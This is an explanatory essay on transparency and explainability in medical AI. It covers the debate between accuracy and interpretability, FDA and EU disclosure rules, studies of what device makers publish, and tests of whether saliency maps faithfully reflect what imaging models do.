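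Experts can reject a program's advice because the program is opaque or because it has made even a minor mistake. Suppose 100 patients on a ward are going to deteriorate. An opaque model flags 90 of them and staff act on two-thirds of its alerts, so 60 patients get help. A readable model flags only 85, but staff act on 80% of its alerts, so 68 get help. These figures are invented, and staff may not respond better to a readable model, but if they did, the more accurate model could help fewer patients.

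Some users don't treat accuracy as the main aim. Hatherley and colleagues describe interviews in which some pathologists said they wanted software only to point out suspicious areas of a slide, which they would then judge for themselves. One said the software didn't have to be very accurate.

All this is a strong objection to approving a model because it did well on stored data. It is weaker against London, who also wants trials that compare the model with standard care and measure outcomes that matter to patients. Such trials include doctors' reactions to the model. In Copenhagen, a model beat dispatchers on past calls, but a trial then showed that it did not significantly help them. Hatherley and colleagues therefore give hospitals a reason to compare readable and opaque models in trials with real users, but no reason to expect the readable ones to do better.

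### Whether a result carries over

Grote describes the case for reliabilism as an argument from consistency. If doctors accept a drug whose mechanism is unexplained because trials show that it works, they should accept an unexplained model on the same terms. He objects that drug effects found in trials often carry over to ordinary practice, while a model can fail in another hospital in the same city.

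A drug acts on the body, and bodies work much the same way in every hospital. A model's output also depends on factors such as the cameras a hospital uses and how its staff label data. Grote gives the example of a network for diabetic eye disease. It outperformed specialists during development, but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

The difference is one of degree, because the results of drug trials don't always apply in the clinic either. London himself points out that patients there often differ from those in trials. But doctors usually have some idea which differences matter for a drug, such as age or kidney function, while few would think to doubt a diagnosis because of the lighting in the examination room.

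Grote's objection supports additional testing in a wider range of places more directly than it supports explanations. He says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well in new settings, but he favours neural networks with some interpretable parts because he thinks transparency helps people notice when a model relies on something irrelevant. Blackman and Veerapen answer that disclosing the training data would reveal many of the same problems, and that a wrong output can come with a sensible-looking explanation.

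### How opinion divides

Blackman and Veerapen based their finding of no consensus and no trend on a search of six databases in May 2024. They kept 34 papers, published in 25 journals over six years, and excluded any that stated a view without arguing for it. They marked each paper as for or against and kept a running total. They also cite an earlier systematic review that found no definitive agreement.

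London was the figurehead of the side that Blackman and Veerapen call reliabilist, and Floridi of the side they call principlist. Blackman and Veerapen's view is close to London's when a clinician makes the decision. Their count cannot show which side is right, or even which view is more common among doctors, because people who accept the usual practice have little reason to write a paper defending it.

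Part of the disagreement may be about what words mean. Erasmus and colleagues argue that a complicated network is as explainable as a simple one, because its weights and inputs still account for its output. They hold that complexity makes the explanation harder to understand, so any trade-off is between accuracy and understanding.

Specialists who had to write practical rules came closer to agreement. In *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)*, Aldea, Salto-Tellez and colleagues report the work of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology. A biomarker is a measurable sign of disease or of response to treatment, and an AI-based one might be a pattern that a network detects on a tissue slide. The panel included cancer doctors, computer scientists, ethicists and a patient advocate. They used the Delphi method, voting anonymously over four rounds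 with the chance to revise their answers. Consensus required at least 75% of the panel to agree.

The panel classed three things as essential: a sound reference standard for the right answer, good performance, and evidence that the performance holds up across the settings where doctors will use the biomarker. Innani and colleagues report that it rated explainability as recommended but not mandatory, reasoning that reproducible tools supported by clinical trials can be justified without explaining every prediction. The panel gave fairness the same rating, which suggests it didn't consider "recommended" items unimportant. Innani and colleagues themselves think explainability isn't always necessary but does a lot to build trust, especially while a tool is new or the stakes are high.

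The panel asked for different evidence depending on what the biomarker does.

| Type of biomarker | Example | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Measures an established marker from the usual data | Counts the cancer cells that stain for a protein | Agreement with the existing method |
| Predicts an established marker from other data | Estimates from a tissue slide whether a tumour has a mutation | Analytical validation, which checks how accurately it detects the marker |
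| Predicts how the disease will progress | Estimates the risk that a cancer will return | High-quality past data from trials or ordinary care |
| Predicts who will benefit from a treatment | Selects patients for a new drug | The same, plus prospective trials if the treatment is new |

A pathologist can check an AI's count of stained cells by recounting them, but nobody can tell from a slide whether a new drug will work. The panel therefore demanded the strongest evidence for the answers doctors are least able to check.

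### What proof of performance requires

Under London's proposal, a model would have approved uses, much as a drug has approved indications. A hospital could not use a model to decide who can go home just because it accurately predicts deaths under standard care. Developers would look for conditions in which the model becomes inaccurate and test it on data from varied settings. They would then run a prospective trial, which enrols patients before anyone knows their outcomes. In the most informative version, researchers randomly assign patients or wards to care with or without the model and compare outcomes such as deaths.

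Aldea and colleagues also want every biomarker study to report calibration. An overall figure isn't enough, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a model gives 1,000 men and 1,000 women a 20% risk of death each, and 400 of them die. The model looks perfectly calibrated overall, even if 250 women and 150 men died.

Subgroup results reveal such errors, but are reliable only with many patients. In a study of 10,000 people, a minority that makes up 2% contributes 200. If 5% of them have the disease, researchers must estimate the model's sensitivity for that group from ten patients. If the model detects the disease in eight, its true sensitivity for the group could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%. A trial with impressive overall results may therefore provide almost no proof that the model works for the patients about whom doctors are most uncertain.

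London also wants hospitals to keep auditing a model after they adopt it, since patients and practices change. This is difficult because a useful model alters the outcomes it predicts. Suppose the ward network gives 100 patients a 31% risk of deteriorating, and 31 would deteriorate under the usual care. Nurses respond to the alerts, and only 15 deteriorate. In a simple audit, the predicted risk would look about twice as high as the true risk. If the developers then retrained the network on those records, it could learn that such patients are safe, as the pneumonia models did with asthma. To avoid this, the hospital has to record what staff did after each alert, or keep a comparison group of patients whose nurses don't see the alerts.

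## The view that makers must disclose how a system was built and tested

Test results help a doctor only if somebody has published them. The imaginary dosing program, 98% reliable overall but only 70% reliable for patients with failing kidneys, would do the most harm if its maker advertised only the first figure. Advocates of disclosure want makers to say how they built a system, whose data they used, how they tested it and where it fails. They don't insist on reasons for each output, so they can accept an opaque model. Regulators have found disclosure easier to adopt than Rudin's demand for readable models, though much of their guidance on it is not binding.

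### Institutional explanations

Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, argue that doctors need a reason to trust the people behind a system, which neither accuracy scores nor heatmaps provide. They call this an institutional explanation. It covers the system's purpose, the value judgements built into it, the designers' work with doctors, their efforts to avoid bias, and the plans for checking the system once it is in use.

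Theunissen and Browning borrow a comparison from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. A patient who signs a consent form before delicate surgery trusts the surgeon because of the years of training, licensing boards, oversight by peers and professional codes rather than the form, which would be worth little without them. They think accuracy scores and heatmaps depend on trust in institutions in the same way.

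Disclosure also has a weakness, because a nurse has no way to verify a company's account of its own product. Surgeons earn trust partly because a board can refuse them a licence. An institutional explanation likewise needs someone outside the company who can check it and act on what they find.

Doctors can learn a good deal about a system's reliability from disclosure, even without any post hoc explanation. Theunissen and Browning use the philosopher Emily Sullivan's example of a network that detects melanoma in photographs. Doctors diagnose melanoma largely by looking, and the network learned from pictures of skin, so a dermatologist has a rough idea of what it does. If the maker discloses that most of the pictures showed light skin, the dermatologist also knows to be wary of its answers for dark skin. Dermatologists would defend their own reliability similarly, by describing their training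 and the kinds of skin they know best.

Theunissen and Browning also describe a friend who had finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy. Her doctors pressed her to have another round because a model predicted that it would significantly lower the chance of the cancer returning. They couldn't tell her how its makers had trained it, which cancers it was most reliable for, what it based the prediction on, or when it had last been evaluated. An attribution would have shown only what the prediction was based on. The other three facts are about the system, so a one-page document could have provided them for every patient.

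### Comparing a patient with the people in the data

The most practical use of disclosure is letting a doctor check whether a patient resembles the people a model learned from. Suppose the documented ward network learned from 20,000 hospital stays, including 200 by pregnant women, six of whom deteriorated. Pregnancy normally raises a healthy woman's pulse, and six cases are too few for the network to have learned much about when a fast pulse in pregnancy is a warning. A doctor with a pregnant patient therefore has good reason to discount its estimate.

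The comparison gets harder when a patient is unusual in several ways. If 10% of the 20,000 patients were over 85, 3% were on dialysis and 5% had just had surgery, and these traits were unrelated, only about three patients would have had all of them. A table that listed each group separately would make the data look much more adequate for such a patient than they were.

A network may work well for a group that was rare in its training data, if the illness looks the same in everyone. It may also work badly for a group that the data covered fully. For example, more data on Black patients would not have corrected the American system that predicted the cost of their care instead of their needs. Makers therefore have to publish results for each group as well as the make-up of the data.

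The same case shows that disclosure can reveal things an attribution cannot. If the makers had documented that the model predicted spending as a proxy for need, any reader could have objected.

The disclosure should also cover thresholds. Suppose lowering the ward score's threshold from 7 to 6 would catch five more deteriorating patients a month and cause 60 more false alarms. Statistics can supply those two numbers, but someone has to decide whether catching the extra patients justifies the extra false alarms. Theunissen and Browning point out that doctors who settle such questions alone risk paternalism and overtreatment. If the maker sets the threshold without disclosing it, nobody at the hospital knows that there was a choice.

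### What a document would have said about asthma

Theunissen and Browning think the asthma pattern supports their view. They agree with London that the prediction was accurate and blame the confusion on doctors who assumed all patients had received the same care. An attribution would only have confirmed that asthma lowered the predicted risk. They doubt an interpretable model would have helped either.

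This last claim doesn't fit the history, since the researchers discovered the pattern by reading a rule. But they couldn't tell from the rule alone that the cause was how hospitals treated these patients, which appears nowhere in the model.

The developers could also have documented that the model predicted deaths under normal hospital care and that nobody should use it to decide whom to send home. They could have written this without knowing about the asthma pattern, and it would have covered chronic lung disease, chest pain and any similar patterns they hadn't found. The warning would have protected patients only if the hospital read and followed it.

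### When the account goes out of date

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible while doctors had little else to go on. Eight months later the virus had mutated, it was infecting a wider range of people, and doctors knew much more about treating it. The model was the same, but the original reasons for trusting it no longer held.

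They conclude that makers should state when they will next audit a system, and that doctors should hear about remaining uncertainty as well as past results. Without such checks, a fault can last for a long time, as it did in pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure blood oxygen. The early tests took place in a mostly white community. A 2020 study found that the devices often overestimated oxygen levels in people with darker skin, which made sick patients look safer than they were.

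### Which rules are binding

American and European rules all draw partly on this view, but they differ greatly in legal force. Most also call for some explanation of the individual output, usually with a qualification.

| Rule | Legal force | Reasons for each output? |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision support (2016) | Binding law | The clinician must be able to review the basis |
| FDA guidance on that exemption (2026) | Advice | Recommended |
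| US, Canadian and British transparency principles (2024) | Advice | When available |
| US model card rule for health-record software | Binding, but the government has proposed removing it | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Binding once it applies | Where applicable |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Binding once it applies | Yes, for certain listed uses |
| EU medical device rules | Binding law | No |
| EU data protection law | Binding law | For some automated decisions |

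### An American exemption for advice that clinicians can check

In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. Makers of exempt software do not need the FDA's permission to sell it. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace from a heart monitor.
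- It works with medical information of the kind clinicians discuss, such as symptoms, single test results or treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional with recommendations.
- It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

The fourth condition makes openness a substitute for FDA inspection if it lets a doctor check the software's advice. Software that fails any of the conditions is still legal, but it counts as a device and the FDA oversees it. Any network that reads X-rays fails the first condition, however much its maker publishes.

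The statute doesn't define "basis". The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's nonbinding interpretation. The agency recommends that makers describe in plain language the intended patients, the inputs, the general method, the data it is based on and the results of validation studies. A doctor should be able to judge whether the data represent their own patients and for which groups the software's performance is untested or variable. The FDA applies these recommendations to all software "regardless of the complexity", so in principle an opaque network could qualify.

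However, the FDA also asks for information about the individual case, such as missing or unexpected values, and says it helps if the doctor can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, a program reads a woman's medical record and suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It learned from 100,000 cases at 10 sites, and its maker has published its purpose, its intended users and a summary of its performance. The FDA would still treat it as a device because the maker doesn't adequately disclose which inputs it uses or give enough detail about the development and validation data, such as how cases were spread across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups. Another reason is that the doctor can't see which variables most influenced the recommendation.

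The first two faults are failures to disclose information about the system, and the third is the lack of an explanation for the individual patient. If the ward networks gave advice that wasn't urgent, the documented one would fail on the third point and the undocumented one on the second. The FDA has in effect combined two of the four views, at least for software whose makers want to avoid FDA oversight.

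The agency also expects doctors to understand what the inputs mean. Its guidance describes a program that predicts heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a common blood test. The agency would not target this program for regulation, but would regulate it if the maker added genetic variants whose relevance nobody has established. This resembles Lipton's requirement that each input have an intuitive meaning.

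### No time to review

The FDA doesn't think software for urgent decisions can meet the fourth condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. It adds that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. The heart disease program would lose its favourable treatment if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke is a device, as is software that monitors hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings for signs that a patient is deteriorating.

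All three ward alerts would therefore probably be devices, including the points score if a hospital ran it as software that set off an alarm. This seems too strict as a claim about what clinicians can review, since a nurse can add up the four items in under a minute. It is easier to defend as a decision about which software needs outside checks, because a readable score can still be inaccurate and a hurried nurse can't easily check its accuracy.

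The FDA published this version on January 29, 2026, to replace its January 6 version, deleting only a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. Covington (2026), a law firm, explains that the FDA had moved the time limit from the third condition to the fourth without changing its overall approach. The firm adds that the agency still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical. A program that predicts deterioration within three days could reasonably be classed either way.

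### What the FDA asks device makers to tell users

For AI that does count as a device, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts said in their 2024 principles that makers should describe the training and test data, summarize clinical studies, and disclose known biases and failure modes, margins of error, and any groups of patients that the data represent poorly. Makers should also explain how a hospital can test the device on its own patients, and how they themselves will monitor it and handle changes.

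The list includes the device's logic, but only when it is "available and easily understood". This is a sensible concession to opaque models, but it is lenient because it lets a maker leave out an explanation that is hard to follow.

The principles are more original on timing. A hospital needs the full details when it decides whether to buy a device, but a nurse may need only one sentence while using it. The regulators suggest on-screen warnings at high-risk steps or when the software receives certain inputs. For example, the documented ward network could display "few pregnant patients in the training data" whenever a nurse opened a pregnant patient's record, which would be far more useful than the same sentence deep in a long manual.

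The principles are not compulsory, and the regulators describe them as considerations for good practice. The American Medical Association has pushed for more formal advice. According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, the association urged the FDA to finalise a draft guidance and welcomed its recommendations on labelling and on reporting validation results.

### The model card rule

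A model card is a short, standardized document that describes a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. A 2024 US rule made similar disclosure compulsory for federally certified health-record software. Since the start of 2025, the software's makers have had to let users see 31 items of information about each predictive model they supply. These include uses the developer warns against, who was in the training data, results from external validation, and a schedule for updates.

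The model card requirements are the closest that American law has come to requiring an institutional explanation, and the government has proposed abolishing them. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a fact sheet from the office that runs the certification programme, describes a proposed rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven more. One of the revisions would delete the model card requirements. The office's general reasons for the changes are that the criteria cover features already well established in the market, duplicate other rules or impede innovation. The model card requirements remain in force unless a final rule removes them.

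The complaint that model cards are duplicative is fair for a model that the FDA has already reviewed. It is weaker for decision support software that is exempt from FDA oversight, because a model card may be the only description of the model that any rule requires. To be exempt, the software must let clinicians review the basis for its advice, but the exemption doesn't prescribe a list of items to disclose, and the FDA's list is only a recommendation.

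### Language models that the device maker didn't build

Disclosure becomes harder when a company builds a medical product on someone else's large language model, because the company may not know how that model was trained. In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that asked for comments by October 19. It is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy.

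The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices includes the idea of a voluntary file about the underlying model. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes how it would work. The language model's developer would tell the FDA about the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its results for different groups, its safeguards and how the developer would give notice of updates. The FDA would keep the file confidential, and a device maker could refer to it in an application if the developer agreed.

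A confidential file may satisfy a regulator, but it does not directly help a doctor who wants to compare a patient with the training data. It is still an improvement if nobody outside the developer would otherwise have the information. Developers may not submit one, however, because the FDA acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose". The agency asks what would make a voluntary file useful.

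A medical product may also behave differently if the developer updates the language model it uses, even though the product's maker has changed nothing, and its documentation may then no longer be accurate. The Epic model had the opposite problem, since it stayed the same while the world changed. The FDA suggests testing a changed product again against the same benchmarks, and asks how makers should deal with changes they didn't initiate.

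The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has suggested similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them, and that the monitoring might require new legal powers. If the agency did go ahead, disclosure would matter more, because doctors would be using products in which the makers still expected to find faults.

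The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and developers of language models, objects to testing for general "competency". It wants evaluations of specific tasks that identify where a system is reliable, where it isn't and what remains uncertain. Those findings are much of what an institutional explanation should contain, but the Chamber is describing what makers should find out rather than what they should publish.

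It is unclear how many products this would affect. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* puts the number of authorised AI devices at about 1,450 and says that none appears to use generative AI. However, Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, in which a language model handles the conversation and a fixed protocol determines the result. Whether UpDoc is an exception may depend on how much of a device has to be generative for it to count as using generative AI.

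### What European law requires

Kiseleva, Kotzinos and De Hert (2022), in *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities*, examined ten EU laws that impose duties of transparency and found that none defined the term. The duties included publishing information, keeping records, reporting to authorities and making sure that people understood what they were told. The paper concluded that transparency is best treated as a general principle, with explanation as one of several ways to achieve it. It divides the duties by audience because developers need records for themselves, clinicians need information from developers, and patients need information from clinicians.

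They were writing about a draft of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024. Most AI that needs outside approval as a medical device is "high-risk" under the Act, and Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for users "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Makers must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and arrangements for human oversight. The instructions must also include results for particular groups and information about the training data "when appropriate", and information that helps to explain an output "where applicable".

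In 2022 Kiseleva and colleagues complained that the draft didn't define what it meant to interpret an output, and the final text doesn't either. A nurse who knows that a risk score is well calibrated can interpret it in one sense, but not in another if she doesn't know why the patient received that score. A maker could comply with the first reading by publishing good calibration data, while the second would require an explanation of each output or an interpretable model.

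Article 86 goes further and gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part AI played in certain decisions about them, and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers only uses listed in an annex to the Act, which include deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, sorting emergency calls and triaging emergency patients. It doesn't cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device. A patient could therefore have a right to an explanation when AI is used to triage them in an emergency department, but not when it is used to analyse their scan.

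Under the Act as adopted, the rules for the listed uses were to apply from August 2, 2026, and those for AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed revising the medical device rules in a way that would also stop the Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to devices. If lawmakers adopted that change, Article 13 would no longer apply directly to most of the systems discussed here.

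The medical device rules, which have applied since 2021, already require instructions that state a device's purpose, intended patients, performance and remaining risks. They don't require an explanation of individual outputs. Makers of implants and of devices in the highest risk class must also publish a summary of the clinical evidence, but much diagnostic software is exempt because it falls into lower classes.

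### The disputed right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions about them. Since before it took effect, lawyers have argued about whether this means an explanation of a particular decision or only a general description of the system. The regulation's non-binding introduction mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached, but its articles don't use that phrase.

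The EU's Court of Justice largely settled that argument in 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of how the system had used her data to reach its result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how different data would have changed the result, might be sufficient. If the company claimed that the details were a trade secret, it had to give them to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

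It remains disputed when the right applies in medicine. It covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and a doctor usually makes the final decision. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else draws strongly on it. A hospital that discharged everyone below a certain predicted risk, with a doctor's signature as a formality, might be in the same position as a lender that follows a credit score, but probably not if the doctor weighed the score against an examination. Both cases concerned credit, so they are an uncertain guide to how a court would treat clinical advice.

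### What makers publish

The public can learn very little about authorised devices from their published summaries. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the summaries of 1,012 devices out of 17 for reporting such things as the source of the data, the type of model and its performance. The average score was 3.3. Scores rose by only 0.88 of a point after the American, Canadian and British regulators published their first set of principles for machine learning in 2021. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no measure of performance.

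Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found similar gaps in the summaries of 691 devices cleared up to 2023. About 47% of the summaries did not state the study design, 53% did not give the training sample size, and over 95% gave no demographic information about the patients. The case for disclosure rests largely on doctors being able to compare their patient with the patients in the data, and a doctor who relied on the public summary could not do this for nearly all of these devices.

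European products do no better on disclosure. Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, drew up 55 questions about how a product was developed, tested and used, and looked for answers in the public documents of 14 radiology products approved for sale in the EU. The products scored between 6.4% and 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. The documents often lacked information about training data and the limits of safe use. All 14 products were in a risk class for which makers don't have to publish a summary of the clinical evidence.

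These scores measure what an outsider can find. A hospital may learn more from the manual or by asking during a purchase, and the FDA sees test results that it doesn't publish. Points systems like these also treat every item alike, although a missing list of failures matters more to a doctor than a missing model type. But the gap between the top and bottom European scores suggests that secrecy isn't commercially necessary, since companies in the same market, under the same rules, chose to publish very different amounts of information.

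## Whether explanations describe what the model did

Doctors can learn from disclosure how a system performs in general, but not why it flagged a particular patient. Developers add post hoc explanations to provide that reason. Critics such as Rudin argue that these explanations are not faithful to the model. Researchers have tested this claim on saliency maps and, more recently, on the reasons language models write.

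### True to the model or agreeable to an expert

An explanation is plausible if it matches what an expert would expect. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an explanation that is faithful but not plausible. A flawed classifier separates sick patients from healthy ones by reading patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlights the background is faithful because the classifier used it, but no radiologist would look for a tumour there. A heatmap that highlighted the tumour would be plausible but false, because the classifier did not use the tumour to classify the image.

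An explanation is plausible if it fits medical knowledge and faithful if it describes what the model did. It can be both only if the model uses the evidence a doctor would use, and the doctor often wants to find out whether the model does.

Lago and colleagues, who work at the FDA, suggest testing explanation methods for consistency first, then plausibility, then faithfulness, and showing doctors only the methods that pass all three. This order seems risky because the heatmap that exposed the flawed classifier would score badly for plausibility, so a developer might discard the method that revealed the fault.

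### Four tests

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a large network's output, so researchers can't simply mark an explanation right or wrong. They use indirect tests instead:

- They replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and draw the map again. If the map stays the same, it can't have depended on anything the network learned.
- They delete the regions that the map ranks highest and record how quickly the output changes. They can also start from a blank image and restore those regions first.
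- They apply several methods to the same output and see whether the maps agree.
- They compare the map with an outline that a radiologist has drawn around the disease.

Comparing a saliency map with an expert's outline of the abnormality measures how plausible the map is. If they don't match, there is a problem with either the map or the model, but the comparison can't identify which. Checking that the map changes when the model's weights are randomised is a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent them. Deleting the highlighted regions and measuring the change in the model's output is the most direct test of faithfulness, but it can mislead when the model has more evidence than it needs.

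Suppose a network gives a 90% chance of pneumonia if it finds a shadow in either lung, and 10% if it finds none. A patient has shadows in both lungs. Blanking out either lung alone leaves the output at 90%, so a test that removes one region at a time would make both shadows seem irrelevant. A Shapley attribution would give each shadow 40 of the 80 percentage points. Both results are correct, because the first measures the effect of removing a single shadow, while the second averages each shadow's effect over the orders in which the shadows could be added. Two methods can therefore disagree without either being wrong, but a doctor who sees only one result may draw the wrong conclusion.

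Lago and colleagues also describe checking an explanation method on a decision tree, because researchers know the right explanation for an interpretable model. A method should not be trusted if it fails this check, but passing does not guarantee that it will work on a network with millions of weights.

### Maps of networks that had learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the randomisation test. They took a network trained on everyday photographs and randomised its weights one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. They redrew the saliency maps after each step.

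Plain gradient maps, the pixel-by-pixel kind described earlier, changed substantially, as did maps from Grad-CAM, a widely used form of class activation mapping. But Guided Backpropagation, a variant that ignores negative influences as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same picture throughout. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image without using a trained model.

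Adebayo and colleagues first reported that randomisation had no effect on Guided Backpropagation. In a correction on their code page, they say that randomising the layers nearest the image does distort the method's maps, but the map from a fully randomised network still looks very much like the original image.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels had been shuffled. The networks memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Some explanation methods still produced maps that traced the handwritten digit. Adebayo and colleagues compare shuffling the labels to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the explanation stays the same when the diagnoses are random, it can't have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

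Other methods gave mixed results. After randomisation, maps from the integrated gradients method still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs, which indicate whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, soon bore no relation to the original ones. A doctor looking at the picture might miss a change that a statistician could detect from the numbers.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that some of these results may reflect the chosen tasks more than the methods. When an image shows a handwritten digit on a black background, a map has little to highlight except the digit, and Adebayo and colleagues themselves found the effect especially strong in such images. The objection is less convincing for photographs with detailed backgrounds. Grad-CAM passed, so the experiment counts against particular methods rather than all saliency maps.

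### Maps compared with radiologists' outlines

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested seven saliency methods on networks trained to recognise ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding on the test images, and their outlines served as the reference. Three other radiologists then marked the same images to show how closely experts agree.

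Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but on average its maps overlapped with the reference about a quarter less than the outlines drawn by the second group of radiologists. Its hit rate, the share of images in which the map's hottest point fell inside the reference outline, was 29% lower than theirs. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. But for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's maps overlapped with the reference more than the radiologists' outlines did.

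The most puzzling result was for support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes. The networks detected them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97, but the hottest point on the map landed on the device in only 36% of images. Grad-CAM works in large patches, so it was unlikely to trace a thin wire. The networks may also have recognised these patients partly by something else in the image, in which case a map that pointed elsewhere might have been faithful. Saporta and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether the model or the map was at fault. Running the networks again with the devices covered up would have helped to show which it was.

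### Newer tests on medical images

Better overlap doesn't prove that a map is faithful, either. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) reports on networks trained to identify three types of brain tumour on MRI slices from 233 patients. One version had extra training to keep its Grad-CAM maps consistent when the image was flipped or cropped. This raised the hit rate from 27% to 36%, so the maps looked better to a radiologist. But results on the faithfulness tests were mixed. The score for restoring regions improved from 0.73 to 0.78, the score for deleting them worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better), and a third score stayed at 0.57. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the extra training improved plausibility without a clear gain in faithfulness.

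For pituitary tumours, the ordinary network was correct about 95% of the time, although the hottest point on its heat map fell on the tumour in only 7% of slices. Earlier research had shown that parts of these slices outside the tumour indicate its type. A heat map that misses the tumour may therefore accurately show that the network isn't relying on the tumour.

A map can also look good but do badly in a deletion or restoration test. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, Grad-CAM gave more focused maps of chest X-rays than some rival methods, but it scored 0.594 when researchers kept only the regions it ranked highest. Randomly chosen regions scored 0.683. This is a reason to be cautious about the test, as the paper says, and equally about the maps.

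Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* how such a test can go wrong. They applied seven saliency methods to a network that classifies breast MRI scans and deleted the highlighted regions in several ways. The table gives the scores for three of the methods and for deletion in random order. A lower score means the network lost confidence faster, which suggests a more faithful map.

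| Order of deletion | Regions painted black | Regions hidden inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

When Poolpol and colleagues deleted regions of a scan by painting them black, none of the three heatmap methods clearly beat random deletion. The likely reason is that the network had never seen a scan with black squares, so its confidence collapsed whichever regions were missing. When they instead made the network skip the regions in its calculations, all three methods beat random deletion easily. A manufacturer could therefore make the same heatmap look faithful or worthless by choosing how to test it. The network was right only 57% of the time, so the methods may rank differently on a more accurate one.

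The two best methods got the same score but produced noticeably different maps for scans without a lesion. A doctor shown only one of these maps could not tell that a method with the same score had highlighted different areas.

The worst results come from vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, asked such models whether chest X-rays showed particular findings. They covered each of 256 patches of the image in turn, recorded how much the answer shifted, and compared these shifts with the model's attention heatmap. A perfect match would give a correlation of 1. For MedGemma, a medical model from Google, the correlation was −0.10 on one collection of X-rays and 0.06 on another, so the heatmap was almost no guide to which patches affected the answer.

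Another model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer 99.1% of the time when it received the question without the X-ray. A doctor might find its heatmap convincing even though the model had barely used the image.

Sadanandan and Behzadan ran two ordinary X-ray classifiers through some of the same tests, and their Grad-CAM maps matched radiologists' outlines much better than chance. This suggests the problem was with the vision-language heatmaps, not the tests. But the classifiers' success was modest. When they restored regions in the order one classifier's map ranked them, the score was 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random order.

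### "False hope" and "ersatz" understanding

Two groups of critics rejected post hoc explanations in 2021, before most of these results appeared. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called current approaches to explainable AI in health care a "false hope". They objected, according to Innani and colleagues, that the methods often fail when a doctor has to make a decision about an individual patient. They see thorough validation as a better way to make AI safe, a view close to London's.

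Hatherley and colleagues say that Babic and colleagues regard post hoc explanations as rationalisations that give doctors only "ersatz" understanding.

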